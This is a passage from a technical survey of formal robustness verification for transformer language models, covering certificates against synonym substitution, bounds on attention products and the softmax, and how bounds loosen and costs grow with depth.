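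g(i, j) = min( g(i−1, j) + wᵢ · e(xᵢ),  g(i−1, j−1) + minₜ wᵢ · e(t) ),

where xᵢ is the original word and t ranges over its alternatives. The first option keeps word i and the second changes it. The final bound is the smallest g(n, j) for j from 0 to b. With 20 words, eight alternatives each and at most three changes, this takes 180 inner products and a table of 84 entries, and it covers all 596,001 sentences.

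Suppose the linear bound is 2.5 for the original sentence, and the worst substitutions at five positions lower it by 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If all five words may change, the bound falls to −0.3. If at most three may change, it is 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4, which is positive and so certifies the answer. The stretched hull gives 2.5 − 3 × 1.0 = −0.5, which in this case is worse than the −0.3 obtained with no limit on the number of changes.

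The dynamic programme minimises the linear bound exactly, but the linear bound may itself be far below the true margin. Xu and colleagues tested the method on transformers that classify film-review sentences by sentiment:

| Training | Bounds | Accuracy, no changes | Certified, 1 change | Certified, 3 changes | Certified, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Interval | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
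| Ordinary | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Certified | Interval | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Certified | Interval, then linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

The interval results are the same for one change as for six, as expected, since the boxes let every word change. Linear bounds helped a lot with the transformer that was trained normally. They did not help with the normally trained LSTM, where certified accuracy was at most 0.6% with every method. After certified training, linear bounds added less than one percentage point.

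### Limits on derivatives

Another approach limits how fast the output can change as the embeddings move. Bouri and colleagues do this with S-GBT, short for Smooth Growth Bound Tensor. If an embedding vector x moves by δ, they bound the change in an output F by

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

Here Mⱼ is a bound on the first derivative of F with respect to coordinate j, and Tⱼₖ is a bound on the second derivative with respect to j and k. Training adds both sets of bounds to the loss, which pushes the model towards small and slowly varying derivatives.

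The second term does not improve the formula as a certificate, so any benefit from it has to come from the training. Mⱼ holds over the whole input domain, so if the domain is convex, the first sum is already a valid bound by the mean value theorem, and adding a positive term only loosens it. A second-order bound can be tighter if its first term uses the actual gradient at x, but this one uses Mⱼ instead.

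Bouri and colleagues derived the limits for LSTM and convolutional networks, but not for transformers. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, their convolutional network kept the correct label on 90.7% of texts under one attack, compared with 67.3% for an earlier method that limits only first derivatives. On IMDB the figures were 92.3% and 84.3%. The abstract calls these results "certified robust accuracy", but they come from running three attacks. They are therefore only upper limits on robustness, because attacks can miss a great deal, as the enumeration by Huang and colleagues showed.

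The 90.7% also counts only texts that the network classified correctly to begin with. Its accuracy on the full Yahoo test set was 63.3%, down from 72.6% with ordinary training, so the 90.7% is equivalent to about 57% of all the test texts.

### How far a ball reaches

Certificates for transformers usually use balls, and whether they cover any change of word depends on the radius. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked this for BERT-tiny, an encoder with 4.4 million parameters. For each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary, they measured the distance to the nearest other token, again by the largest change in any coordinate. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The certificates used radii of 0.001 to 0.002, or 3 to 7% of the smallest distance and 1 to 2% of the median.

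Each of these balls therefore contains only the original token's embedding. Even with a ball around every position, the region contains only one prompt, and running the model once gives its answer. This kind of certificate doesn't show whether changing "nurse" to "plumber" would change the answer.

It does prove that small changes to the embeddings, in any direction and at all positions at once, leave the answer the same. This matters if an attacker can write directly to the embedding layer, or if someone rounds the stored embeddings to save memory. Zhang and colleagues say they target continuous changes, like those from gradient-based attacks, and list discrete tokens as outside their scope.

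Enlarging the ball is not a promising fix. The radius would have to grow by a factor of 15 to 30 to reach the other token in the closest pair, and by about 50 to 100 to reach the nearest neighbour of a typical token. Certified rates on GPT-2 already fall steeply between radii of 0.0005 and 0.002. A larger ball also extends equally far in every other direction, where there may be no relevant word. The percentages apply only to BERT-tiny because embedding scales differ between models, but the same check is easy to run on any embedding table.

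### A region around whole paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues also built a region from complete sentences. They took five paraphrases with the same number of tokens, and wrote the region at position t as

Zₜ = x̄ₜ + Σᵢ αᵢ (xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̄ₜ), with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

Here xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the embedding at position t in paraphrase i, and x̄ₜ is the centre. The region is a zonotope that contains the convex hull of the five paraphrases and is larger than it. With only two paraphrases, at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their mean as the centre, the region would be the segment from (−0.5, −0.5) to (1.5, 1.5), which is twice as long as the hull but still has no width. The weights αᵢ are the same at every position, so the region doesn't mix the paraphrases independently at each position.

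The paraphrases spread up to 3,500 times as far as the small balls, so this region covers real changes of wording. But the certificates concern attention in the first layer of BERT-tiny, not the model's label. One property was that a position always attends most to the same token. In three sets of five paraphrases, the certified rate for this property was 43 to 57% for one attention head and 0 to 57% for the other. Both heads had passed almost everywhere in the small balls, so that test did not show a difference between them.

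Running the model on five paraphrases shows exactly whether they get the same answer, and it takes far less computation than a proof over a region containing them. A region is worth the extra computation only if it covers many more prompts than anyone could run, as boxes and hulls at separate positions do.

### Insertions and deletions

All these enclosures assume that the number of positions is fixed and that the tokens at each position correspond. Changing "nurse" to "software engineer" breaks both assumptions. The new prompt has 21 tokens, and everything after the profession moves one place to the right. The region at position 5 now has to contain both the full stop and "engineer", the region at position 6 both "Is" and the full stop, and so on to the end of the question. Seventeen positions have two possible tokens each, so separate boxes or hulls at those positions cover 2¹⁷ = 131,072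 combinations. Only one of these is the original prompt, and the rest repeat or drop words. The 21st position exists only in the new prompt.

The problem is smaller if the question comes first, because then only the full stop after the profession moves. But even simple synonyms can cause it in a modern language model, whose tokeniser may split one word into two or three tokens and leave another whole.

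A verifier can avoid the mismatch by grouping the alternatives by number of tokens and computing one certificate per group. It then runs the model once per group to check that the groups agree. This works well for a single profession. But if eight positions each allow one-token and two-token alternatives, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of lengths, and each needs its own certificate. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* left insertions and deletions to future work in 2019, and Bouri and colleagues still left deletions to future work in 2026.

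## Bounding one attention layer: products of uncertain vectors and the softmax

Once the verifier has a region for every position, it has to carry these regions through the network. Computing queries, keys and values adds no error to a convex hull or a zonotope, because the model only multiplies the embeddings by fixed matrices. The first error comes from the attention score, which multiplies one uncertain vector by another. The softmax and the weighted average of the values add more.

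### Four planes around a product

An attention score is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and the key. Take a single product qk, where q lies between q₋ and q₊, and k lies between k₋ and k₊. Neither q − q₋ nor k₊ − k can be negative, so (q − q₋)(k₊ − k) cannot be negative either. Multiplying this out and rearranging gives

qk ≤ k₊q + q₋k − q₋k₊.

The right-hand side is linear in q and k, so it describes a plane that lies on or above the curved surface qk everywhere in the box. The same argument with the other limits gives a second upper plane and two lower planes. For q in [1, 2] and k in [−1, 1], they are:

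| Plane | Height at the centre (true product 0) | Largest error in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Upper: q + k − 1 | 0.5 | 2, at q = 2, k = −1 |
| Upper: −q + 2k + 2 | 0.5 | 2, at q = 1, k = 1 |
| Lower: −q + k + 1 | −0.5 | 2, at q = 2, k = 1 |
| Lower: q + 2k − 2 | −0.5 | 2, at q = 1, k = −1 |

No other upper plane is tighter at the centre. The product is 2 at the corner (2, 1) and −1 at the opposite corner (1, −1). An upper plane must be at least that high at each corner, and its height at the centre is the average of its heights at the two corners, so it is at least 0.5 there. In general, the error at the centre is a quarter of the product of the widths of q's and k's ranges. The error is zero if either number is known exactly, which is why unchanged keys are so useful in an anchored pair.

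In a head with 64 coordinates, 64 errors of 0.5 add up to 32, and dividing by √64 = 8 leaves an error of 4 in the score. The softmax exponentiates the score, so the result can be wrong by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

An error of this size can remain even when the score has only one source of uncertainty. Suppose every coordinate depends on the same unknown e, between −1 and 1, with q = 1.5 + e/2 and k = e in half of them, and q = 1.5 − e/2 and k = −e in the other half. The true score is 4e², which is never negative. If the verifier uses the same lower plane for every coordinate, the terms in e cancel and the bound is −4. Using different planes for the two halves gives a looser bound. Interval bounds take the lowest value of each product separately and give −16.

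### Choosing between the planes

Shi and colleagues bound each product with one upper and one lower plane, the first of each kind in the table. A closed formula gives these planes, so bounding each product takes constant time. To bound a quotient x/y, they first bound 1/y and then bound the product of x and 1/y in the same way.

Attention makes every position depend on every other. Linear bound propagation normally works backwards from the output, so through an attention layer it would have to track coefficients for all n positions at once. Shi and colleagues instead work forwards through attention, writing each bound directly as a linear function of the perturbed embeddings. This reduces the cost of the backward pass by a factor of n. In their 2020 tests on sentiment classifiers, the resulting bounds were much tighter than interval bounds. The method was still the baseline for new work in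 2026.

The better plane depends on what the network does with the product, so always using the same one is not ideal. Suppose a later step needs an upper limit on qk − k, with the same ranges as before. The first upper plane gives 1, which is exact, and the second gives 2. For qk − 2k, the first plane gives 2 and the second gives 1, which is exact.

The BuFFeT verifier, by Liu and colleagues, uses both planes. At any point, the lower of two upper planes a and b is the tighter bound, but the minimum of two planes is not itself a plane. Liu and colleagues write it as

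min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

They then replace ReLU(x) with a line αx below it, with α between 0 and 1, as verifiers do for ordinary ReLU networks. This gives (1 − α)a + αb, a mixture of the two planes that is a valid upper bound for every α in that range. Setting α to 0 gives the plane used by Shi and colleagues.

BuFFeT has two ways to set α. The faster one picks α = 0 or α = 1 according to whether a − b reaches further below zero or further above it. But if q and k vary independently over their box, a − b always reaches equally far in both directions (from −2 to 2 in the example), so the rule has no basis for choosing unless the verifier also accounts for how q and k vary together. The slower one treats every α as a free parameter and adjusts them all by gradient steps until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive.

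Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including two versions of the compact model TinyBERT, on 140 tasks each. Each of the 1,400 tasks asked how far the embedding of one word could move before the proof failed. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the older method. With six layers, the optimised version certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times. These are the best cases, not averages. The optimised version did worse than the baseline on only one task. Average times on the film-review models, in seconds, were:

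| Model | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

The one- to six-layer models also use a simplified layer normalisation that does not divide by the standard deviation, which removes one of the harder operations to bound.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes two other adjustable bounds for the same products. One mixes planes from earlier work, much as BuFFeT does. The other encloses the product between two quadratic surfaces, then takes tangent planes to them. Both verified many cases that existing methods could not, and their advantage grew with model depth.

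The corner argument applies to both methods, so whatever mixture they use, the error at the centre of the example is at least 0.5 per product. Better planes help by reducing the error elsewhere in the box.

### From scores to attention weights

The usual way to bound the softmax is to split it into an exponential for each score, a sum, and a reciprocal. Shi and colleagues then multiply the exponential by the reciprocal, which adds another product of two uncertain numbers. DeepT avoids this by using an equivalent formula,

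pⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(sₗ − sⱼ)), with the sum over all l ≠ j.

The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number both curve upwards, so a chord between the two ends of the range lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. A verifier can therefore bound each function with a pair of lines. The errors compound, because the lines for the reciprocal have to cover a range that the lines for the exponential have already widened.

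Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, keep some of the curves. Where the exponential or the reciprocal is itself a valid bound of the right shape, they use it instead of a line. They also derive bounds from the logarithm of the attention weight, which is the score minus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. To see the effect, suppose there are two keys and the difference between their scores lies anywhere from −2 to 2. At a difference of 0, the true weight of each key is 0.5, and their formulas give:

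| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines only | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Curved, through exponential and reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Curved, through the logarithm | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The straight-line upper bound is looser here than the constant 0.88, which the weight never exceeds in this range. Wei and colleagues prove that the first curved bounds are at least as tight as the straight lines, and that the upper bound through the logarithm is at least as tight as the other curved upper bound. They prove the same comparison for the lower bounds only with two keys. With more keys there are exceptions, though few appeared in their numerical tests.

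A verifier can tighten both the softmax bounds and the product bounds, since the two improvements are separate. Liu and colleagues tried this on a three-layer model at a fixed radius. Relative to the baseline, the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues raised the lower bound on the margin by 1.2% on average, BuFFeT raised it by 0.5%, and the two together raised it by 1.6%. These small gains suggest that much of BuFFeT's advantage depends on the model and the radius.

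### The exact optimum over score intervals

The margin depends on the attention weights pⱼ through a weighted average Σ cⱼpⱼ, where cⱼ describes how much the value at position j contributes to the margin, so a verifier rarely needs each weight separately. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the exact minimum of this average when each attention score can lie anywhere in its own interval.

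If yⱼ is the exponentiated score of key j, the average is Σ cⱼyⱼ / Σ yⱼ, and raising yⱼ moves it towards cⱼ. The average is lowest when every key whose cⱼ is below it has its highest possible score and every key whose cⱼ is above it has its lowest. The average isn't known in advance, but once the K keys are sorted by cⱼ, there are only K + 1 places to split the list between these two groups.

Take three keys with c = (−1, 0.5, 2) and exponentiated scores between 1 and 2:

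| Keys with the highest score | Σ cⱼyⱼ / Σ yⱼ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 |
| First | 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 |
| First and second | 1 / 5 = 0.2 |
| All three | 3 / 6 = 0.5 |

The exact minimum is 0.125. A verifier that first bounds each attention weight gets a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for all three. Taking the worst end of each range gives a lower bound of −0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises the bound to 0.05, which is still below the exact minimum.

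Sorting takes most of the time, so the calculation scales as K log K. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no valid method using only the coefficients and the score intervals can give a higher lower bound.

They added the method to CROWN, the standard form of linear bound propagation, and tested it on small image classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. These models have a single attention layer and treat each patch of the image as a token. Every pixel could change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. The certified rates below count only images that the model classified correctly to begin with:

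| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | With the exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

On separate small attention blocks, the new method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial. α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of its lines, took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and a branch-and-bound verifier took 268 to 395 seconds. In one of these comparisons, the new method certified 62.5% of cases and the other two each certified 50%. On a block with a residual connection at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN certified 41% and the new method 34%.

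Verification takes longer when the model has a feed-forward part after the attention. On such a model, the combined verifier took 1.13 seconds per image, about ten times as long as CROWN alone. The sorting step took only 0.0002 seconds, and computing the intervals and coefficients it needs took nearly all the rest.

In a test on synthetic attention problems at ε = 0.02, the certified rate fell quickly as the number of keys grew. It was 18% with 4 keys, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and zero with 32, 64 and 128. Looser bounds explain only part of this drop. Between 4 and 128 keys, the average lower bound on the margin fell by 0.33, but the lowest margin found by attack also fell by an average of 0.24, to 0.01, which left almost no margin to certify. More keys do not always mean fewer certificates, since on MNIST the model with 49 tokens had a higher certified rate than the one with 16.

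### Which part of attention is hard

Score intervals allow the scores to vary independently, but in a real model they all depend on the same tokens. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, asks how hard it is to find the exact worst case for one attention head when the verifier accounts for this dependence. The verifier bounds the head's output along one chosen direction, such as its direct contribution to the margin between Yes and No.

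The softmax is easier to bound than the products of uncertain vectors. If the scores change, the total change in the attention weights is at most half the spread of the score changes (the largest minus the smallest), however many keys there are. The difficulty of bounding the products depends on whether the query can vary.

If it can, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens, when each token varies in a box. Ataei proves this by encoding maximum cut, a known hard problem that asks how to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. At the corners of the boxes, every coordinate of the two tokens is −1 or 1, and these values encode the division. The head's weights encode the links, so the highest possible score gives the size of the best cut. The difficulty grows with the length of the token vectors.

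Approximating the answer can also be hard. Ataei proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an upper bound accurate to within 1/200 of the output's full range for heads of this kind whose score can vary over an interval of length 1.12 to 2. This variation is moderate, since raising a score by 2 multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. The proofs require boxes, and the question remains open for balls when there are more keys or the values vary.

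If the query is fixed, the exact worst case over a box, zonotope, convex hull or ellipsoid can be computed to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Ataei solved 17,280 such cases on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, in a median of 0.13 seconds each.

### An exact algorithm for lists of tokens

The result that matters most for prompts is that lists of alternative tokens are also easy for one head, even if the query varies. To see how the algorithm works, suppose the query is a fixed question mark, and the two words before it each have one synonym. The head computes an exponentiated score w and a value v for every token:

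| Token | w | v |
|---|---|---|
| First word, original | 1 | 2 |
| First word, synonym | 3 | 1 |
| Second word, original | 1 | −1 |
| Second word, synonym | 2 | 0 |
| Question mark | 1 | 0 |

The output is Σ wv / Σ w, with one row for each position. Because of the shared denominator, the best choice for one word seems to depend on the other. The algorithm avoids this by asking whether any choice of words gives an output below some number λ. That happens exactly when

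Σ w(v − λ) < 0,

and each term in this sum depends on only one position. The verifier can therefore pick the smallest term at each position separately.

For λ = 0.4, the first word contributes 1.6 or 1.8, the second −1.4 or −0.8, and the question mark −0.4. The smallest total is 1.6 − 1.4 − 0.4 = −0.2, so some choice of words gives an output below 0.4. For λ = 0.3, the smallest total is 1.7 − 1.3 − 0.3 = 0.1, so no choice gives an output below 0.3. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0.3 to 0.4 converges to the exact minimum, 1/3, which the two original words produce.

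If the query position also has a list, the verifier repeats the calculation for each candidate query and keeps the lowest result. With 20 positions and nine possible words at each, there are nine queries with 19 × 9 + 1 = 172 keys each, or 1,548 query-key pairs. Thirty halvings narrow the interval by a factor of a billion and involve computing about 46,000 terms, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible prompts.

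This algorithm solves the problem of synonym substitution for a single attention head, but it needs a short list of possible vectors at each position and independent choices across positions. The second layer of a transformer meets neither condition, because the vector at a position now depends on other tokens as well as its own. With nine words per position and causal attention, the first position still has nine possible vectors in the second layer, but the second can have 81, the third 729, and the twentieth 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The choices are also no longer independent, since a vector at position 3 that comes from one choice of first word cannot occur with a vector at position 4 that comes from another.

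Multiple heads are a problem even in the first layer. Each head has its own denominator, so a single λ no longer turns the total into a sum over positions. The verifier can get a valid bound by solving each head exactly and adding the results, but this bound may be loose because different heads may have their worst cases on different prompts.

The final token in the nurse prompt is always a question mark, so its query is fixed in the first layer. From the second layer on, its query depends on the profession. If the verifier then replaces the possible vectors with boxes, it faces the case that Ataei proves hard.

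### Bounding one operation at a time

For continuous regions with a varying query, Ataei gives an approximation with guaranteed accuracy. It treats the products of attention weights and token changes as additional variables and arranges them in one large matrix. It requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that any real input satisfies and that a convex solver can handle. This lets the verifier track how the scores and values change together. The error of this conic bound shrinks with the square of the radius. Ataei also proves that no bound based only on score intervals and the range of each value can match this on every head.

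The comparison with CROWN covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts, at a position with five keys. Each normalised token vector could move by a small percentage of its length. The table gives the median error of each bound as a share of the range over which the head's output actually moves:

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
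| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Varying | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

In this test, CROWN used the softmax bounds by Wei and colleagues, but its error was still more than twice the range of the output when the query varied and the radius was 1%. Interval bounds were worse, with median errors of 570% to 1,920%. The conic bound was tighter than CROWN in all 5,760 cases tested.

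The conic bound is much slower to compute than CROWN, which took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case. The conic bound took a median of 22 seconds with a varying query and five keys, 115 seconds with nine keys, and 382 seconds with thirteen. These times are for one head at one position, so applying the method to all 144 heads at every position of even a 20-token prompt would take a great deal of computation.

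Ataei attributes CROWN's larger errors to the way it bounds one operation at a time. The corner argument shows that a plane above a single product must be too high at the centre of the box. The centre of every box corresponds to the same input, the original prompt, so the errors of all the operations add up there, even if no input could make all of them large at once.

The variance in layer normalisation is the simplest example. In GPT-2 small, it is the average of 768 squares, one for each centred coordinate. If the vector moves by a distance of at most ρ, the squared changes in these coordinates sum to at most ρ², so they contribute at most ρ²/768 to the variance. A verifier that bounds each squared change separately has to allow almost the full ρ² for every coordinate, so its bound on their sum is 767 times too large.

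This argument applies to the curved part of a function, which remains after subtracting the function's best linear approximation at the original input. Ataei proves that, for a single layer of operations, no choice of slopes can remove the excess. With several layers, the leading part of the excess also remains, provided the slopes approach the true derivatives as the region shrinks. The output of an attention head also has a linear part, so the theorem does not fully explain the results in the table. But it is consistent with the finding that giving α-CROWN between 20 and 500 optimisation steps changed its median error relative to the conic bound by less than 0.1%.

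To test the theory directly, Ataei ran CROWN on the curved part of GPT-2 blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The theory predicted that CROWN's bounds would be too large by a median factor of 140 (range 33 to 722). For the 96 cases with the smaller radii, the predicted and measured factors had a rank correlation of 0.98, and CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as predicted.

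## How bounds loosen and costs grow with depth, vocabulary and answer length

The bounds on one layer's output become the input region for the next. The verifier then treats errors in those bounds as real uncertainty, and each later layer enlarges these errors and adds its own.

### From one layer to the next

Interval bounds can widen even when a network returns its input unchanged. For example, a layer could replace two numbers x and y, each between −1 and 1, with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Applying this layer twice gives back x and y. After the first application, interval bounds put both outputs between −√2 and √2, but leave out the fact that the two cannot both equal √2 at once. After the second, they put x between −2 and 2. The widths double every two layers, so after 12 layers they are 64 times too large.

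Linear bounds and zonotopes make no error here, because every step is linear. Their errors come from curved steps and grow faster than the widths do. For a product of two uncertain numbers, doubling both widths quadruples the error. As a rough model, suppose each layer turns a width w into 2w + w², where 2w is ordinary stretching and w² is the error of the relaxation:

| Starting width | After 6 layers | After 10 layers | After 12 layers |
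|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.066 | 1.8 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 27,000 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Stretching alone would double 0.01 at each layer, turning it into 41 after 12 layers. In this model the bounds look usable for several layers and then become useless within a few more. Making the region ten times smaller delays this by only about three layers.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of depth on sentiment classifiers for Yelp reviews. They let the embedding of one word move and computed how far it could go before the certificate failed. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the label, since no valid radius can reach that far. These are averages over ten texts, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate:

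| Layers | Radius, interval bounds | Radius, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006 | 0.187 |

The radii probably shrank because the bounds became looser. The last column rises slightly with depth, so there is no sign that the deeper models were more fragile.

### Dividing by an uncertain spread

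Layer normalisation can turn a moderate error into a very large one because it divides by a standard deviation that is uncertain. Suppose a vector has the centred entries 1, 1, −1 and −1, so its standard deviation is 1. If each entry may move by 0.5, interval bounds allow the standard deviation to fall to 0.5 while the first entry rises to 1.5, so the upper bound on the normalised entry is 3. If each may move by 0.9, the bound is 19. If each may move by 1, the lower limit on the variance is zero, and the bound stays finite only because of the small constant c added to the variance. With c = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 632.

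Before the learned scaling, no entry of a normalised vector with d entries can be larger than √(d − 1), because the entries sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. For d = 4, the limit is √3, or about 1.73. Zhang and colleagues found that plain interval bounds reached widths of about 10¹⁵ in BERT-tiny's first layer. Their verifier applies the √(d − 1) limit, which caps the width at every normalisation, however large the earlier errors were. BERT-tiny's vectors have length 128, so the limit on each entry is 11.3, while a typical normalised entry is about 1. The limit keeps the bounds from growing uncontrollably but is rarely tight enough to give a certificate by itself.

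Shi and colleagues instead trained models without the division in layer normalisation. For one-layer models on Yelp, the certified radius was 27% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, compared with 0.17% for standard layer normalisation. Accuracy hardly changed (91.5% against 91.7%).

### Multiplying sensitivity constants

A simpler way to handle depth is to give each layer a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. The constants of successive layers multiply. Over 12 layers, a constant of 1.1 per layer gives 3.1 in total, 1.5 gives 130, and 2 gives 4,096. If the margin is 2.5 and its constant is 4,096, the certificate covers inputs within a distance of 2.5/4,096, or about 0.0006.

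A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a Lipschitz constant of 2 per layer is not pessimistic. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that if the added result is just a copy of the input, the network's constant doubles at every layer. Trained layers can have much larger constants. Zhang and colleagues calculated constants of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7 for the layers of a four-layer transformer with vectors of length 8. Their product is about 57,000, and 12 layers at the same average rate would give 2 × 10¹⁴.

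Newhouse and colleagues tried to keep the whole model's Lipschitz constant small through training. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so they changed how it scales the scores. They also removed layer normalisation and replaced the sum of input and result with a weighted average, which stops the constants from multiplying as long as the vectors stay small. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. They matched the baseline only by letting the constant rise to 10²⁶⁴.

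That constant is a poor predictor of how the model behaves on real text. The model's largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. A Lipschitz constant of this kind has to hold for every possible input, including combinations of worst cases that never occur together. Bound propagation only needs to cover the region around one prompt, so it can usually give much tighter bounds.

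### Time and memory

The cost of bound propagation depends on the number of layers L, the number of tokens n and the length d of the vectors. One run of the model takes time proportional to L(n·d² + n²·d), where the second term comes from attention. The other methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Time | Numbers to store for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the model | 1 run | n·d |
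| Interval bounds | About 2 runs | 2·n·d |
| Backward linear bounds at every layer | Up to about L·n·d runs | 2·n²·d² |
| Zonotope with g generators | About g runs, plus the products | g·n·d |

Bounding the final margin takes one backward pass, but every relaxation inside the network also needs bounds on its inputs. For the tightest result, the verifier makes a separate pass for each input. On a 20-token prompt, GPT-2 small has at least 12 × 20 × 768 = 184,320 of these inputs. The coefficients between two layers link all 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers in one layer to all 15,360 in the other. That is 236 million coefficients for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds, which together take up 1.9 gigabytes in a 32-bit format. For a 1,000-token prompt, the same matrices would take up 4.7 terabytes.

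Shi and colleagues introduced a forward pass through attention that avoids most of these links between positions. On small Yelp classifiers, it cut the time from 144 to 26 seconds and left the average certified radius unchanged at 0.136. Working forwards through the whole network took 13 seconds, but the radius fell to 0.084. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) covers splitting the work across several devices. More devices raise the largest size that fits in memory, but the computation still grows just as fast with n and d.

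A zonotope's generator count g grows with every nonlinear step. The feed-forward part of a GPT-2 small layer has 3,072 nonlinear units per position, so 20 positions add 61,440 generators. Storing their coefficients for one layer's 15,360 numbers takes 3.8 gigabytes, and after 12 layers the total reaches 45 gigabytes. Verifiers therefore merge the smallest generators into a box. This saves memory but discards correlations, so the bounds widen again in later layers.

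### One linearisation for many layers

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this growth by not working layer by layer. They again use small balls around the embeddings, and mainly verify that each position keeps attending most to the same token.

Within a layer, they use polynomial zonotopes, which may also contain products of the unknowns. In the earlier example with an attention score of 4e², a polynomial zonotope keeps the e² term and gives the exact minimum of 0 instead of −4. Their version also includes equality constraints, such as the attention weights summing to one. For the top target, they can skip the softmax, since it preserves order, and show only that the top score stays above each of the others.

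Multiplying shapes with g and h terms creates g × h new terms, which would be about 590,000 per attention score in GPT-2 small, so a verifier has to drop most of them or bound the score without listing them. With either approach, passing polynomial zonotopes through successive layers fails within a few layers. On the four-layer model at a radius of 0.005, this method certified 12.5% of top targets in the third layer and none in the fourth, although 95% and 80% survived an attack. It also certified none in the second layer of GPT-2 small.

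Zhang and colleagues therefore treat everything before the layer of interest as one function f and approximate it once, at the original prompt x₀:

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + error.

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Each column of J, multiplied by the radius, becomes a generator. Eight tokens in GPT-2 small give 8 × 768 = 6,144 columns. The method keeps the 128 largest and combines the others and the error into one extra generator per token. Each token then has 129 generators, however many layers f contains. All tokens share the 128 main unknowns, so the method preserves correlations between positions. On the four-layer model, the calculation took 45 seconds for five inputs, compared with about 1,040 seconds for the layer-by-layer calculation.

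The result is a proof only if the error term covers the true error everywhere in the ball. That depends on how much the derivatives can change within the ball, and Zhang and colleagues have no tight formula for the maximum change. They estimate it by computing the derivatives at 30 sampled points, taking the largest change, and multiplying it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.

The largest value in a sample may be below the true maximum, so all the paper's results beyond the first layer, and all its results about a model's final output, are well-tested estimates and not computed proofs, although the paper calls them certified and sound. A factor of 1.5 proved too small in the GPT-2 output test, where an attack changed the next token in two cases that had passed. With a factor of 2, attacks on the outputs of BERT-tiny and GPT-2 found no counterexample in 450 cases, but these include the cases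 that had prompted the change. In the last layer of the four-layer model, 85% of top targets passed at a radius of 0.005 but only 80% survived an attack, which cannot happen with a sound method.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a proven limit on the error from Lipschitz constants. They defend the sampled estimate by noting that it is at most 1.33% of this limit, but that does not show that the estimate is large enough. The proven limit is at least 75 times larger than the estimate, and using it would make most certificates impossible. At a radius of 0.005, the limit after three layers is 125, in a model where normalisation keeps every entry below 2.65 before scaling.

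### Top attention targets in GPT-2

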